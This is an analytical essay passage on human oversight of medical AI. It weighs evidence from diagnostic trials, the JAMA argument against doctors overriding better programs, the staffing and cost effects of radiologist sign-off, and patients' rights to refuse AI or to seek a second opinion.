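At the usual cut-off for a positive scan, the program's help raised the readers' sensitivity from 94.3 to 96.8 per cent and their specificity from 46.7 to 50.1 per cent. Even with that help, they flagged about half the men without significant cancer. Twilt and colleagues suspect that readers were more reluctant to miss a cancer than to cause an unnecessary biopsy. But that caution can't explain the program's lead in area under the curve, because this measures how well a reader ranks patients, regardless of the cut-off.

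The readers changed their rating in a third of the 3,660 assessments after seeing the program's output, moving 278 scans from negative to positive and 330 from positive to negative. Less experienced readers benefited most and, with the program's help, outscored unaided experts. The experts gained less, no doubt partly because they had less room to improve.

The conditions may have favoured the program. Most of the scans came from hospitals that had also supplied images for its development, and the readers had only six practice cases on an unfamiliar online workstation. With more practice, the readers might have learned when to trust the program. The researchers also suggest letting the program diagnose some patients alone, when its confidence is high, while people read the remaining scans and a team of specialists supervises decisions about biopsies.

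Researchers have made similar comparisons with large language models, the text-generating programs behind ChatGPT. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists three randomised studies that scored doctors alone, doctors with a model and the model alone. Goh and colleagues tested 50 doctors on diagnosis in 2024, and 92 doctors in 2025 on *management*, the choice of what to do next. McDuff and colleagues had 20 doctors list up to ten possible diagnoses for difficult published cases. The last column below shows how much of the gap between unaided doctors and the model was closed when doctors used the model.

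| Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with program | Program alone | Share of lead captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate MRI (Twilt) | 0.882 | 0.916 | 0.947 | 52% |
| Diagnosis, 6 cases (Goh, 2024) | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Management, 5 cases (Goh, 2025) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| Diagnosis, 302 cases (McDuff, 2025) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |

The program alone did best every time. Putting a doctor in charge of it removed almost none of its advantage in the management trial but nearly all of it in Goh's diagnosis trial, so the size of the loss must depend on more than whether the doctor or the program is better alone. The reason for the large loss is unclear. Goh and colleagues suggest that doctors may have asked the model poor questions, fixed on their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions, but they didn't test these explanations. Of the three, only dismissing a suggestion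 is an override. A doctor who asks a poor question may never see the right answer, and better training or software could fix that without reducing the doctor's authority.

### From written cases to real patients

In all three language-model studies, the doctors and the models worked from written cases. Someone had already questioned the patient and selected and organized the relevant facts, which is a large part of a doctor's job.

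Brodeur and colleagues came closer to ordinary practice in a 2026 paper in *Science*. One of their six experiments used 76 real cases from a Boston emergency department and gave the model only the brief information that staff record when a patient arrives. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* reports that OpenAI's o1-preview gave the exact diagnosis, or one very close to it, in 67 per cent of cases, compared with 55 and 50 per cent for two attending doctors. The gap between the model and the better doctor was about nine patients. The model never saw an image or a patient. The experiment supports the claim that models can diagnose well from real notes, but it can't show whether a doctor's override would have helped, because the researchers didn't test a doctor and the model working together.

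In a study by Zeltzer of 461 real visits, a program questioned patients in an online chat and recommended treatment. A doctor with access to the recommendation then saw the patient and made the final choice. Judges rated the program's recommendations higher than the doctors'. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes this account of the study, written by two people who favour autonomous AI.

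Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* gives several reasons for caution about this result. The visits were to a virtual urgent-care clinic, mostly for simple respiratory or urinary complaints, and the judges weren't blinded. The program made no recommendation in 21 per cent of cases because its confidence was too low, so the comparison leaves out the hardest cases for it. Doctors had access to the recommendations, but busy ones may not have read them. The study still suggests that giving a doctor the final say doesn't guarantee a better decision, at least for simple complaints.

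Medical Economics describes a 2023 randomised trial in which people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI system reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under usual care. The system may have done better simply because it could adjust doses more often than a clinic can, so the trial doesn't show that checks by doctors would have made its decisions worse.

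### The argument that human checking will worsen care

In August 2026, *JAMA* published an essay in which Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla used these findings to argue against human checking in general. They claim language models already match or beat doctors at gathering information, making diagnoses, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing some chronic diseases. They argue that once a program is consistently better than doctors at a task, doctors who correct it will add more errors than they remove. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some such tasks, "maybe many", by 2030. According to epocrates, they find their conclusion unsettling but probable.

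Emanuel is a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, where Baker-Butler is a research fellow. Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI and has also invested in Curai Health, an online primary-care company run by his son Neal. Both Khoslas could profit if regulators let software treat patients without a doctor. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* attacked the journal for publishing them. The American Medical Association (AMA), the essay's most prominent critic, also has an interest, because it represents doctors whose work is at stake. These interests are a good reason to check how each side uses the evidence, but they don't show that either is wrong. Prasad describes physicians' response to the essay as fierce but considers its central claim entirely possible.

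Emanuel told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that if AI is right 99.9 per cent of the time, doctors who try to correct it can introduce errors too, and that the better the AI gets, the more likely their corrections are to be mistakes. The arithmetic supports him, because review helps only if it fixes more errors than it adds. Right answers would outnumber wrong ones by 999 to one, so a doctor who fixed half the wrong answers could spoil no more than about one right answer in 2,000, and few people are that reliable. But the calculation assumes that doctors will overrule the program as readily as before, and they might learn to do so less often as it improves.

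The claim that programs are better than doctors is much stronger for reading scans than for whole consultations. It is plausible for particular products that read prostate MRIs or chest X-rays, although the sepsis program shows that hospitals need to test each one. For whole consultations, most of the evidence comes from simulations. Eric Topol, a prominent writer on medical AI, called the claim unproven for that reason, and Southwick reports that Emanuel accepts the need for more studies in real clinics. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, makes the same objection in TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* and adds that some studies contradict the essay. Emanuel replied that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that the essay's forecast is about the next four years. That is a fair defence of the forecast, but it is not a reason for hospitals to stop checking today's programs.

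Much depends on whether a program can get the facts from the patient. Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, agrees that AI will often beat doctors when it is given well-chosen facts. But he doubts that patients know which facts matter, and he cites an Oxford study in which a model diagnosed cases much better from the written text than from descriptions by members of the public. Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that those people were describing somebody else's symptoms. When the case mentioned the worst headache of the patient's life, for instance, a participant typed "bad headache". A real patient probably wouldn't have made that mistake, but might well have left out something that seemed unimportant.

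The counter-evidence cited is a test of Google's AMIE, a program that questions patients by text. Physician raters judged its questioning about the main complaint favourably in 97 per cent of consultations, compared with 50 per cent for the doctors tested. But the patients were actors, and the doctors weren't used to consulting by text chat. Neither study settles how well a program would question someone who is frightened, confused or in pain.

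The essay's central claim, that human checking makes a better program worse, rests largely on Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical. According to Medical Economics, combining people and AI improved results when the people were better alone, but made them significantly worse when the AI was better alone. Zeltzer's study and the prostate study fit this pattern. ScreenTrustCAD does too. One radiologist and the program together found more cancers than the researchers estimated for the program alone, but the program was no better than the radiologists it was assisting.

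A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone. That is a weaker result than finding that they did worse. If teams do about as well, a hospital might reasonably keep the doctor for other reasons, provided it can spare the doctor's time. In the management trial, assisted doctors scored within a point of the model, so involving a doctor doesn't always cause a large loss in performance.

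The essay also cites chess, where by 2017 programs playing alone had overtaken the best teams of people and computers. In chess, however, the person and the program have the same information. A radiologist who re-reads an X-ray is in much the same position, so the essay is more persuasive about sign-off than about a GP's power to depart from the result. A GP often has information about the patient that the program lacks, and is then less likely to repeat the program's mistake. A GP could have had such information for most of the important findings missed in Moscow.

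In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji questions whether better performance on these tasks leads to better health. He writes that hospitals have spent decades improving measurable steps in care and have learned that patients don't always benefit. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary-care clinics, where a language model improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often treatment failed.

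Emanuel could answer that the Kenyan clinicians still made the decisions and may have failed to make good use of the model's advice. The trial can't rule that out, because nobody tested the model alone. Ranji's objection still applies to most of the essay's evidence, since a higher score for taking a patient's history may not help the patient. The objection is weaker for a test that looks for a particular disease, where a miss can delay treatment and researchers can count the cases found later, as MASAI's researchers did with interval cancers.

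The AMA's main reply is that medicine involves more than these tasks. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, Whyte says he doesn't think performing a diagnostic test is the practice of medicine. This answers the essay's broader predictions about doctors, but it does little to defend sign-off. If reading a test is only a small part of a doctor's work, a program could read it while the doctor explains the result and discusses treatment. Whyte also doubts that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. He may be right, but patients' preferences don't show whether doctors or language models make fewer mistakes.

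Wachter similarly compares doctors to hotel and apartment doormen. People expected automatic doors to replace doormen, but doormen also take in parcels and listen to residents' complaints, and expensive buildings still employ them. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone, whereas keeping a doctor in charge of decisions that a program makes better could. Both are good arguments, and a hospital could accept both by employing doctors but not letting them overrule a better program on a question with a definite answer.

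Many medical questions don't have a definite answer. A doctor writing in NDTV's *Dr. ChatGPT Is Getting Remarkably Good At Diagnosing Health Problems* imagines two men of 68 with the same slow-growing prostate cancer. Immediate treatment could leave them incontinent, and the two may feel differently about that risk. Suppose a program recommends surgery for both, and a doctor talks to one of them and agrees to wait. A study that marked decisions against a fixed answer would count this as a harmful override, even though the doctor has only taken the patient's wishes into account. The calculation with *r* and *w* works for judging whether a man has cancer, but not for deciding what he should do about it.

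Even where a program is clearly better than doctors, the essay's evidence doesn't require removing them altogether. The lost cancers in the worked example were missed because the radiologist could dismiss alarms. A service could require a second opinion before anyone dismisses a high-scoring alarm and still let any doctor order more tests after a "normal" result. If the GP orders a CT scan for the man with the cough, the worst outcome is an unnecessary scan, with its cost, radiation and perhaps another false alarm. Ordering the scan can't cause the program to miss a cancer it would otherwise have found.

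## What a required human route costs in staff, money and waiting time

If the GP orders a CT scan after a "normal" report, the scan uses a scanner slot and some of a radiologist's time. Every human check takes staff time, but the four duties require very different amounts.

Suppose a hospital service takes 1,000 X-rays a day and has software that could clear 400 of them. Radiologists read the other 600 under either rule. If they had to sign off every X-ray, they would also have to read those 400. If they read cleared X-rays only on request, and 5 per cent of all patients asked for a person, there would be 50 requests a day. The software would have sent about 30 of those patients' X-rays to a radiologist anyway, so the requests would add only about 20 readings.

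| Duty | Human readings on an ordinary day | Readings the service needs staff for |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-off on every result | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Override | 600, plus any that doctors query | About the same |
| On-request alternative | 620 | 620 |
| Standing fallback | 600 | 1,000 |

An override costs little because the hospital pays for a human reading only when a doctor doubts the software's result. If doctors queried one cleared X-ray in 50, radiologists would have eight more to read. A standing fallback, which keeps readers in reserve in case the software fails, also costs little if they can spend the meantime on work that can wait, such as routine scans. If the hospital pays them to stand idle, the fallback costs as much as having a human sign off every result.

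These counts exaggerate the work that clearance saves because they weight every X-ray equally. In the German screening study, radiologists spent about half as long on mammograms tagged "normal" as on the others. If the same held here, the 400 cleared X-rays would take only a quarter of the day's reading time. Nash and colleagues add that radiologists left with only the difficult images may tire sooner and need more breaks.

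### How a small margin becomes a long wait

If the hospital's radiologists can read 650 X-rays a day but a sign-off duty requires them to read 1,000, the backlog grows by 350 every working day. After 20 days, 7,000 X-rays are waiting, and a patient X-rayed that evening will wait nearly 11 working days if the radiologists read them in order. The wait keeps growing until the hospital finds more readers or takes fewer X-rays.

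The hospital would have had this backlog before it bought the software, and the duty prevents the software from removing it. A hospital with enough radiologists for 1,050 readings a day could sign off everything without a growing queue, so the argument about delay would be much weaker there.

With 620 readings a day, the queue is stable. The simplest formula for the average time between an X-ray joining the queue and a radiologist finishing the report is:

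mean time in the system = 1 / (capacity − demand)

At 620 readings this gives 1/30 of a working day, or 16 minutes in an eight-hour day. At 640 it gives 1/10 of a day, or 48 minutes, so a 3 per cent rise in work triples the time. The hospital could reach 640 just by re-reading a random 20 of its cleared X-rays each day, the kind of monitoring Nash and colleagues suggest. A service near its limit therefore has to allow staff time for its safety checks as well as for patients who want a person to read their X-rays.

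The formula assumes that X-rays arrive at random around a steady average, that most readings are short and a few are long, that nobody leaves the queue, and that the service has run long enough for average times to stabilise. It also treats the whole department as one very fast reader. With 13 radiologists who each read 50 X-rays a day, the corresponding formula gives about 23 and 55 minutes, a 2.4-fold rise instead of a tripling. Real departments also have busy mornings and close their routine lists at night, so these figures are not predictions of actual waits, but they illustrate how steeply waits rise as a service approaches full capacity.

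If the software breaks down for ten working days, 3,500 X-rays pile up. Once it restarts, a service that can read only 30 extra X-rays a day needs about 117 working days to catch up.

### Britain's shortage of readers

Many British departments are closer to the overloaded hospital than the stable one. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, which covers every department in the country, puts the shortage at 2,313 full-time consultants, or 32 per cent of the number needed, and forecasts a 40 per cent shortage by 2030. The college represents radiologists and campaigns for more of them, but NHS waiting figures support its complaint. NHS England aims for every report to be ready within four weeks. According to the college's *NHS spent record £1.4bn on short-term fixes to radiologist shortage*, 940,900 scan results in England took more than a month in 2025, slightly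 fewer than the year before. That total includes CT and MRI scans. Clearing chest X-rays would speed up those results only by giving the people who read the scans more time.

Hospitals cover part of the consultant shortage with overtime, temporary staff and outside reporting companies. In 2025 they spent £362 million on these, of which £241 million went to the companies. The college calculates that the total would pay for 3,033 full-time consultants, more than the number missing. Hospitals couldn't hire that many immediately, because training takes years. But 38 per cent of departments had a recruitment freeze in 2025, and 11 doctors applied for each training post. Budget decisions therefore cause some of the shortage that opponents of a human reading rely on in their argument.

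The relief from clearing normal X-rays may also be shorter than it seems. Over the past five years, demand for complex scans in Britain grew by 5.9 per cent a year and the workforce that reads them by 3.9 per cent. At those rates, the example hospital's 620 daily readings would outgrow its capacity in the third year. X-ray numbers may grow more slowly than CT and MRI numbers, which would delay that point.

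Adding software while keeping a radiologist has so far reduced the workload in few departments. The Royal College of Radiologists found that 58 per cent of departments use AI to help interpret images. Of those, 13 per cent said it had reduced their workload, 15 per cent said it had increased it, and the rest saw no change. One radiologist complained that software slowed down stroke reporting because radiologists had to check its findings and often explain in the report why they disagreed. The survey figures reflect clinical directors' impressions, and they may improve because some of the software was new. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, which reviews 21 studies, found that the efficiency gains were concentrated in normal images, which somebody would still have to open under a sign-off duty.

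### What a reading is worth

Two recent studies of breast screening give very different costs for one human reading of a woman's mammograms. Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025), in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis*, assume that a radiologist costs €79 an hour and reads 29 women's mammograms in that time, or €2.70 per woman. Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, use £25.11 for Britain, based on the average pay of radiologists and radiographers, adjusted for workload and arbitration. At the Swedish speed, £25.11 a reading would amount to about £730 an hour, so the British figure must include much more than the time spent looking at images, or assume much slower work.

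Whether software saves money at all can depend on which prices are used. The table compares the on-request alternative with full sign-off at the hospital with 1,000 X-rays a day, using both sets of mammography prices. It is only an illustration, because chest X-rays have different costs.

| Per day | British prices | Swedish prices |
|---|---|---|
| Saved on 380 human readings | £9,542 | €1,026 |
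| Spent on software for 1,000 X-rays | £5,910 | €1,900 |
| Spent on re-reading 20 cleared X-rays | £502 | €54 |
| Result | £3,130 saved | €928 lost |

The British software cost per image is £2.02 for the licence and £3.89 for computing, governance and staff oversight. A savings claim that includes only the licence would omit nearly two-thirds of the cost. The Swedish column shows the hospital losing money even though it includes only the licence.

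Lyth and colleagues' own model of Swedish screening has a similar result. It follows 1,000 women from age 40 for the rest of their lives, with screening every two years until 74. A second radiologist reads only the three in ten mammograms that the program scores highest. The service saves €20,703 on human readings and pays €20,840 for the licence, yet the strategy is €59,320 cheaper overall because earlier detection reduces the cost of treating cancer. But the researchers assumed that every additional cancer found at screening would otherwise have surfaced between screens (an interval cancer), which roughly halves the number of interval cancers in the model. In the full results of the MASAI trial, published later, interval cancers were only about 12 per cent lower with the program, and that difference could be due to chance. The estimated saving on treatment is therefore probably much too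 high.

False alarms can cost more than the readings that software saves. In the Swedish model, recalling one woman costs €371, as much as 137 readings. The Spanish trial in Córdoba cut radiologists' workload by nearly two-thirds but recalled seven more women per 1,000. At Swedish prices, the service would save about €3,400 on readings for every 1,000 women but spend €1,900 on the licence and €2,600 on the extra recalls. It would lose about €1,100, though it would also find one more cancer. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* reports the same problem when a program is used alone. The program missed 85 cancers, compared with 144 under double reading, but it raised 4,097 false alarms, and total costs rose by 1.35 million Singapore dollars. Using software to assist human readers had the best economic results.

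Hill and Roadevin reach the opposite conclusion for Britain. They simulated 100,000 women invited to screening from age 50, using accuracy figures from the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial.

| Who reads the mammogram | Lifetime cost per woman, compared with two people | Breast cancer deaths per 100,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | – | 1,545 |
| Two people and the program | £73 more | 1,491 |
| One person and the program | £31 less | 1,506 |
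| The program alone | £160 less | 1,535 |

They conclude that the program alone is the most cost-effective choice, even when the software costs twice as much. By their figures, adding a human reader costs about £128 per woman and prevents 29 deaths per 100,000 women, which works out to roughly £440,000 for each death prevented.

British health economists usually measure benefit in *quality-adjusted life-years* (QALYs), or years of life in full health, and Hill and Roadevin treat £20,000 per QALY as good value. By their figures, the human reader costs about £1.3 million per QALY. That looks too high, because it implies that each death prevented gains only about four months of healthy life. If each gained five years, the reader would still cost nearly £90,000 per QALY, well above £20,000. A health service could probably save more lives by spending the money elsewhere.

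Several things could change that verdict. The human reader would be much better value if a reading cost less, closer to the Swedish price. The estimate for the program alone is the least certain of the four, and could plausibly range from a loss of health to a gain. It also comes from a trial in which radiologists read the same mammograms. The simulated program recalls women by itself, which even Vara's new certificate doesn't allow. A service in which people read the flagged mammograms would save less.

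The economic evidence is even weaker for chest X-rays. Vasilev and colleagues found only one study that had calculated actual savings, the Moscow study, which some of them had helped write. It reports that using programs to clear X-rays cut costs by 43.7 per cent over five months, counting both reading and the purchase and maintenance of the software. The programs cleared 54.8 per cent of the X-rays, so if reading costs follow the number of readings, the software cost about a fifth of what was saved on reading. Vasilev and colleagues mention no allowance for the cost of treating disease that the programs missed. The study also didn't incur all the costs of a working service, because radiologists still reported every X-ray.

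### Does waiting for a person delay care?

There is little direct evidence that a review rule delays patients' care, or that dropping one speeds it up. The closest is the Rwandan eye trial, in which patients who had to wait for a human grader were less likely to attend their referral. A study at a Singapore hospital, cited by Vasilev and colleagues, found that a program finished with chest X-rays an average of 819 minutes (almost 14 hours) sooner than radiologists did. This comparison measures the wait for a report and can't show whether any patient got treatment sooner. In the British census, 79 per cent of clinical directors knew of patients who had got worse because of delays caused by staff shortages, but they were not asked about the signature rule.

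A faster report doesn't always lead to faster care. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) report on LungIMPACT, a randomised trial at five NHS trusts that analysed 93,326 X-rays requested by GPs and other primary-care staff. On some days, software moved X-rays it flagged as abnormal up the list for immediate reporting. On other days, the list stayed in its usual order, but radiologists and radiographers could still see the software's findings.

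| Median time from X-ray | Usual order | Abnormal X-rays first |
|---|---|---|
| To the report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a diagnosis of lung cancer | 46 days | 44 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. Patients apparently lost the 13 hours saved while waiting for scans and appointments. People read every X-ray in both groups, so the trial didn't test removing a sign-off duty, but it suggests a limit on what removing one could achieve. If a typical report takes two days and a typical diagnosis takes 46, eliminating the wait for the report can bring the diagnosis forward by two days at most. The gain could be much larger for a patient whose X-ray would otherwise spend a month in a backlog.

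An earlier trial by some of the same researchers suggests that a human reader can be part of a fast service. Radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious ones for a CT scan the same day, and neither change required software. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. Only 49 people in the trial had lung cancer, so the true effect may be smaller, and the same-day scan may account for more of the reduction than the immediate report.

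Removing the reader could also delay some diagnoses. In LungIMPACT, 55 people with lung cancer had an X-ray on which the program found nothing abnormal. The human report noted an abnormality in 22 of them, and their median time to diagnosis was 50 days. For the other 33, whose human reports noted no abnormality either, it was 177 days. The two groups probably differed in other ways, and the abnormality in the report wasn't necessarily the cancer. The program's makers also sell it as an aid, so a product built to clear X-rays on its own might miss fewer cases. Still, any estimate of the time added by human sign-off should also account for the delays when a program wrongly clears someone.

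### Who pays

Under a sign-off duty, the order in which radiologists read X-rays determines who waits. If they read them as they arrive, people with tumours wait behind people with healthy lungs. If they read the flagged ones first, the hospital with capacity for 650 readings a day finishes all 600 flagged X-rays and 50 of the 400 that the software would clear. This protects most of the patients who are ill, but the other 350 people each day join a queue that never clears. Their X-rays are very probably normal, though the queue also includes the few patients whose disease the software missed.

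The burden of an on-request alternative can fall on the people who ask, on everyone else or on the provider. If the 20 extra X-rays a day join the ordinary queue, the simple formula gives an average time of 16 minutes instead of about 10 for everybody who needs a radiologist, which is a small delay for other patients. A separate, slower list would avoid this delay, but a patient who has to wait a month for a person to read her X-ray may feel that she has no real choice. A fee would cover the cost of the reading but limit it to patients who can afford it.

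Much depends on how many patients ask for a human reader. At a request rate of 12.5 per cent, all the spare capacity in the example would be used up, and above that rate the backlog would grow without limit. In LungIMPACT, posters told patients they could opt out and only one did, but those patients were getting a human reading anyway. Nash and colleagues cite a survey in which 80 per cent of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5 per cent endorsed its autonomous use, so demand for a human reader could be far higher once the software is the only reader. A hospital would be wise to offer the choice at a few sites and count the requests before it reduces its staff.

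Providers can buy extra readings from outside companies, but usually at a higher price. Lyth and colleagues put an outside reading at €4.80, against €2.70 in the hospital. Outside reports also create extra work, such as double-checking, which worries 90 per cent of British clinical directors. Reserve readers are the easiest cost for a provider to leave out, because cutting them causes no immediate problems. Hill and Roadevin's list of software costs includes computing, governance and oversight, but not reserve readers. A screening service that took the full £160 per woman as savings would have let go the readers it needed when the software broke down. A health service could instead make the software company pay for reserve readers as a condition of sale. The company would no doubt raise its licence fee, but the hospital could then compare the full price of the software with the price of keeping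 its own radiologists.

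## The patient's claim to refuse an algorithm or ask for a second opinion

A hospital must decide whether a patient who asks for a human reading is entitled to one, whoever pays for it. In 2020 Thomas Ploug, a philosopher at Aalborg University in Denmark, and Søren Holm, a doctor and philosopher at the University of Manchester, argued that patients should be able to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. A patient who used this right could still have an X-ray on equipment that contains AI, but a physician would have to make the diagnosis.

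### Three arguments for refusal

Ploug and Holm's argument from the physician's role runs roughly as follows:

1. Patients often need help to work out what matters to them and to act on it.
2. Physicians give this help while they diagnose and plan treatment, by judging what each patient understands and cares about.
3. A program that makes the diagnosis doesn't give it.
4. Patients are entitled to the help.
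5. Therefore they may insist on a physician's diagnosis.

This is persuasive for the two men with slow-growing prostate cancer, whose choice depends on how they feel about the risk of incontinence. It is much weaker for the man with the cough, because his GP can still talk to him after a program has read his X-ray. Programs have also begun to hold conversations. The Council of Europe's *Report on the application of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2024) contrasts doctors with AI systems that ask no questions unless prompted, but Google's AMIE questions patients at length. However, Google tested AMIE with actors, who had no real decision to make.

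Their argument from bias and opacity is about risks that a patient can't check:

1. A program may be less accurate for some groups of patients than for others.
2. Its reasoning is too opaque for a patient or her doctor to see whether this has affected her result.
3. People may refuse to run a risk of mistaken or unfair treatment that they can't check.
4. Therefore patients may refuse the program.

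*The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (Ploug and Holm, 2020) cites a widely used program that selected patients for extra care and was racially biased. Correcting the bias would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving that care from 17.7 to 46.5. A patient whom the program wrongly passed over would have had no way of knowing it, and so no particular reason to refuse its use. Testing the program on each group of patients would protect her better than a right to refuse. Ploug and Holm also accept that doctors can be biased and that nobody can fully reconstruct their reasoning either, so bias and opacity in algorithms aren't reasons to prefer doctors without evidence that doctors do better.

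The argument from social concern treats the patient as a citizen:

1. People can reasonably worry about what widespread use of AI will do to health care and society.
2. Citizens may act on such concerns if they are rational and can be defended in public debate.
3. Refusing AI in one's own care is a way of acting on them.
4. Therefore patients may refuse it.

Ploug and Holm later regarded this as the best justification for the right. Unlike the argument from bias, it still applies when the program is more accurate than the doctor. A man who fears that hospitals will stop training radiologists could refuse a program even if he believes it is more accurate than any radiologist.

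All three arguments are weaker grounds for requiring the hospital to supply a radiologist instead. A patient who objects to a drug company may refuse its drug, but the hospital doesn't have to make her another. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, which discusses British pathways, makes a similar distinction. Patients may refuse treatment for any reason, but professionals have traditionally decided how to process samples, and it is unclear whether a patient could stop AI from analysing slides of her tissue. A patient who refuses a program and asks for a person instead is also requesting a service that other patients need.

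### Autonomy without a test of reasons

A critic replied in 2020 that Ploug and Holm had reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason. If only rational concerns count, somebody has to judge each patient's ideology or religion. The critic based the right on individual autonomy and social pluralism instead, so the man with the cough could refuse the program without defending his reasons to anyone. But the critic would limit the right in at least three circumstances:

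- when it conflicts with a physician's obligation not to cause the patient unnecessary harm or not to provide futile treatment
- when the costs of implementing it are too high
- when recognising it would deprive other patients of their own rights to adequate health care

This version extends the right to more people but weakens it. A health service short of radiologists could accept this version in full and still refuse most requests as too costly. But the critic is right to object to testing patients' reasons. A receptionist can't sensibly judge whether a patient's fear of AI is a rational political concern, and a patient who knows the approved answer could simply give it.

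### From refusal to a second opinion

In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (2023), Ploug and Holm argue that refusal protects patients less well than a second opinion, an independent assessment of the diagnosis or treatment plan. Their argument has five premises:

1. Individuals have a right to protect themselves effectively against harm.
2. AI will inevitably harm some people through inaccurate and biased decisions.
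3. Informed consent and the right to refuse AI protect people less effectively than a right to a second opinion would.
4. A second opinion protects people effectively against some of this harm.
5. There are no compelling reasons against introducing the right.
6. Therefore individuals should have a right to a second opinion when AI is involved in their care.

A patient who refuses a program avoids its mistakes but gives up its benefits, and her refusal does nothing to correct the error or bias that worried her. Ploug and Holm expect more people to give up the right to refuse as programs improve, much as people habitually agree to consent forms to get what they want. If the man with the cough asks for a second opinion instead, he keeps the program's reading and gets another.

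Doctors make mistakes too, so Ploug and Holm have to explain why AI calls for a special right. They argue that a doctor can reconsider, while a program that doesn't change between readings will give the same answer for the same image, so running it again is pointless. They also argue that automation bias and deskilling make the patient's own doctor less likely to act as an independent check. These are good reasons to get the second opinion from somewhere else, but they don't show that patients whose doctors work without AI need one less. Ploug and Holm accept that widespread deskilling would strengthen the case for a general right.

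A second opinion is least likely to protect patients when the result is "normal". Patients usually seek one because something important is at stake and they have a reason to doubt what they heard. A woman recalled for a possible cancer has both, but a woman wrongly cleared has no reason to doubt her result, even though she needs another reading. The right to a second opinion therefore protects better against false alarms than against missed disease, which is the main worry of people who want a radiologist to sign off every result. It works better for patients with symptoms, since a man who is still coughing a month after a "normal" report has good reason to ask.

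Ploug and Holm would allow another program, rather than a person, to give the second opinion, provided it was independent of the one that made the diagnosis. They also defend a right to be offered a diagnosis from AI alone where this is likely to lead to a better outcome than involving a person. Requiring a physician to sign off on every result would conflict with that right, because patients could not choose a diagnosis made without a physician's judgment.

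In 2025 Ploug, Holm and three colleagues proposed a set of patient rights. The Royal Society of Medicine's *The need for patient rights in AI-driven healthcare* lists four:

- to request an explanation
- to give or withdraw consent
- to seek a second opinion
- to refuse diagnosis or screening based on publicly available data without consent

The researchers argue that regulators who sort AI systems by risk overlook how differently patients may value accuracy, fairness and a doctor's involvement. On their list, patients can refuse only the use of publicly available data, which could presumably include social media posts. In lecture slides from the previous year, Holm (2024) had still listed a general right to refuse AI and receive "human only" care. Withdrawing consent might stop a program from reading the man's X-ray, but it wouldn't by itself entitle him to have a radiologist read it.

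### When each right applies and what it costs

Patients can also *contest* a result, which means challenging how the program or the hospital arrived at it. Ploug and Holm (2020) list thirteen pieces of information that a patient might need to do this. These cover the personal data the program used, the program's accuracy and testing for bias, and the division of work between the program and the staff, including who is responsible for the decision.

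| | Refusal | Second opinion | Contesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the patient acts | Before the program reads the test | After the result | After the result |
| What the patient gets | A physician's diagnosis instead of the program's | Another independent assessment | An explanation, and grounds to ask for a correction |
| Does the patient keep the program's reading? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Main cost | A human reading | An extra reading by a person or program | Gathering information and training staff |

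Much of the work of explaining a diagnosis to a patient who contests it can be done once, because a description of the program's training, testing and accuracy is the same for every patient. Other information is specific to the patient, such as the findings that led to the diagnosis and the probability of each alternative. The Dutch X-ray program, which scores ten kinds of abnormality from 0 to 100, could supply something close to this, though a score isn't a probability. An explanation alone won't reveal a missed tumour, so a patient who wants the X-ray read again needs a second opinion.

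The other two rights cost more as more patients use them. At the hospital that takes 1,000 X-rays a day, if 50 patients (5 per cent) refused the algorithm, the hospital would need only 20 extra human readings. If the same 50 patients wanted a second human opinion after any result, it would need 50 extra readings, which would use up its spare capacity. An independent program could provide the second opinions for much less money.

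Second opinions also take time. Ploug and Holm note that patients can currently get them only for non-urgent care, since another physician has to study the notes and perhaps examine the patient. Yet doctors under time pressure are more prone to automation bias, so an independent check could matter most in emergencies. A second program could give a second opinion within minutes, and that speed is a better argument for using one than its price.

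All three rights depend on the patient knowing that software was involved. Ploug and Holm would therefore require clinicians to tell every patient when AI contributed to the diagnosis, even though they expect few to contest it. *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (Hatherley, 2025) disputes the four main arguments for such a duty, which appeal to risk, patients' rights, autonomy and whether the information is material to the patient. Hatherley is discussing clinicians who use these systems, but the case for disclosure is stronger when a program reads the X-ray alone, because a patient who is told nothing will assume that a radiologist has looked at it.

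### A second opinion from someone who has seen the first

Ploug and Holm define a second opinion as one formed without influence from the views of the treating physician's team. By the same standard, a radiologist who has already seen the program's result can't give an independent opinion on it. When the breast-screening readers in the eye-tracking experiment could see a program's prompts, they found far fewer of the cancers it had missed.

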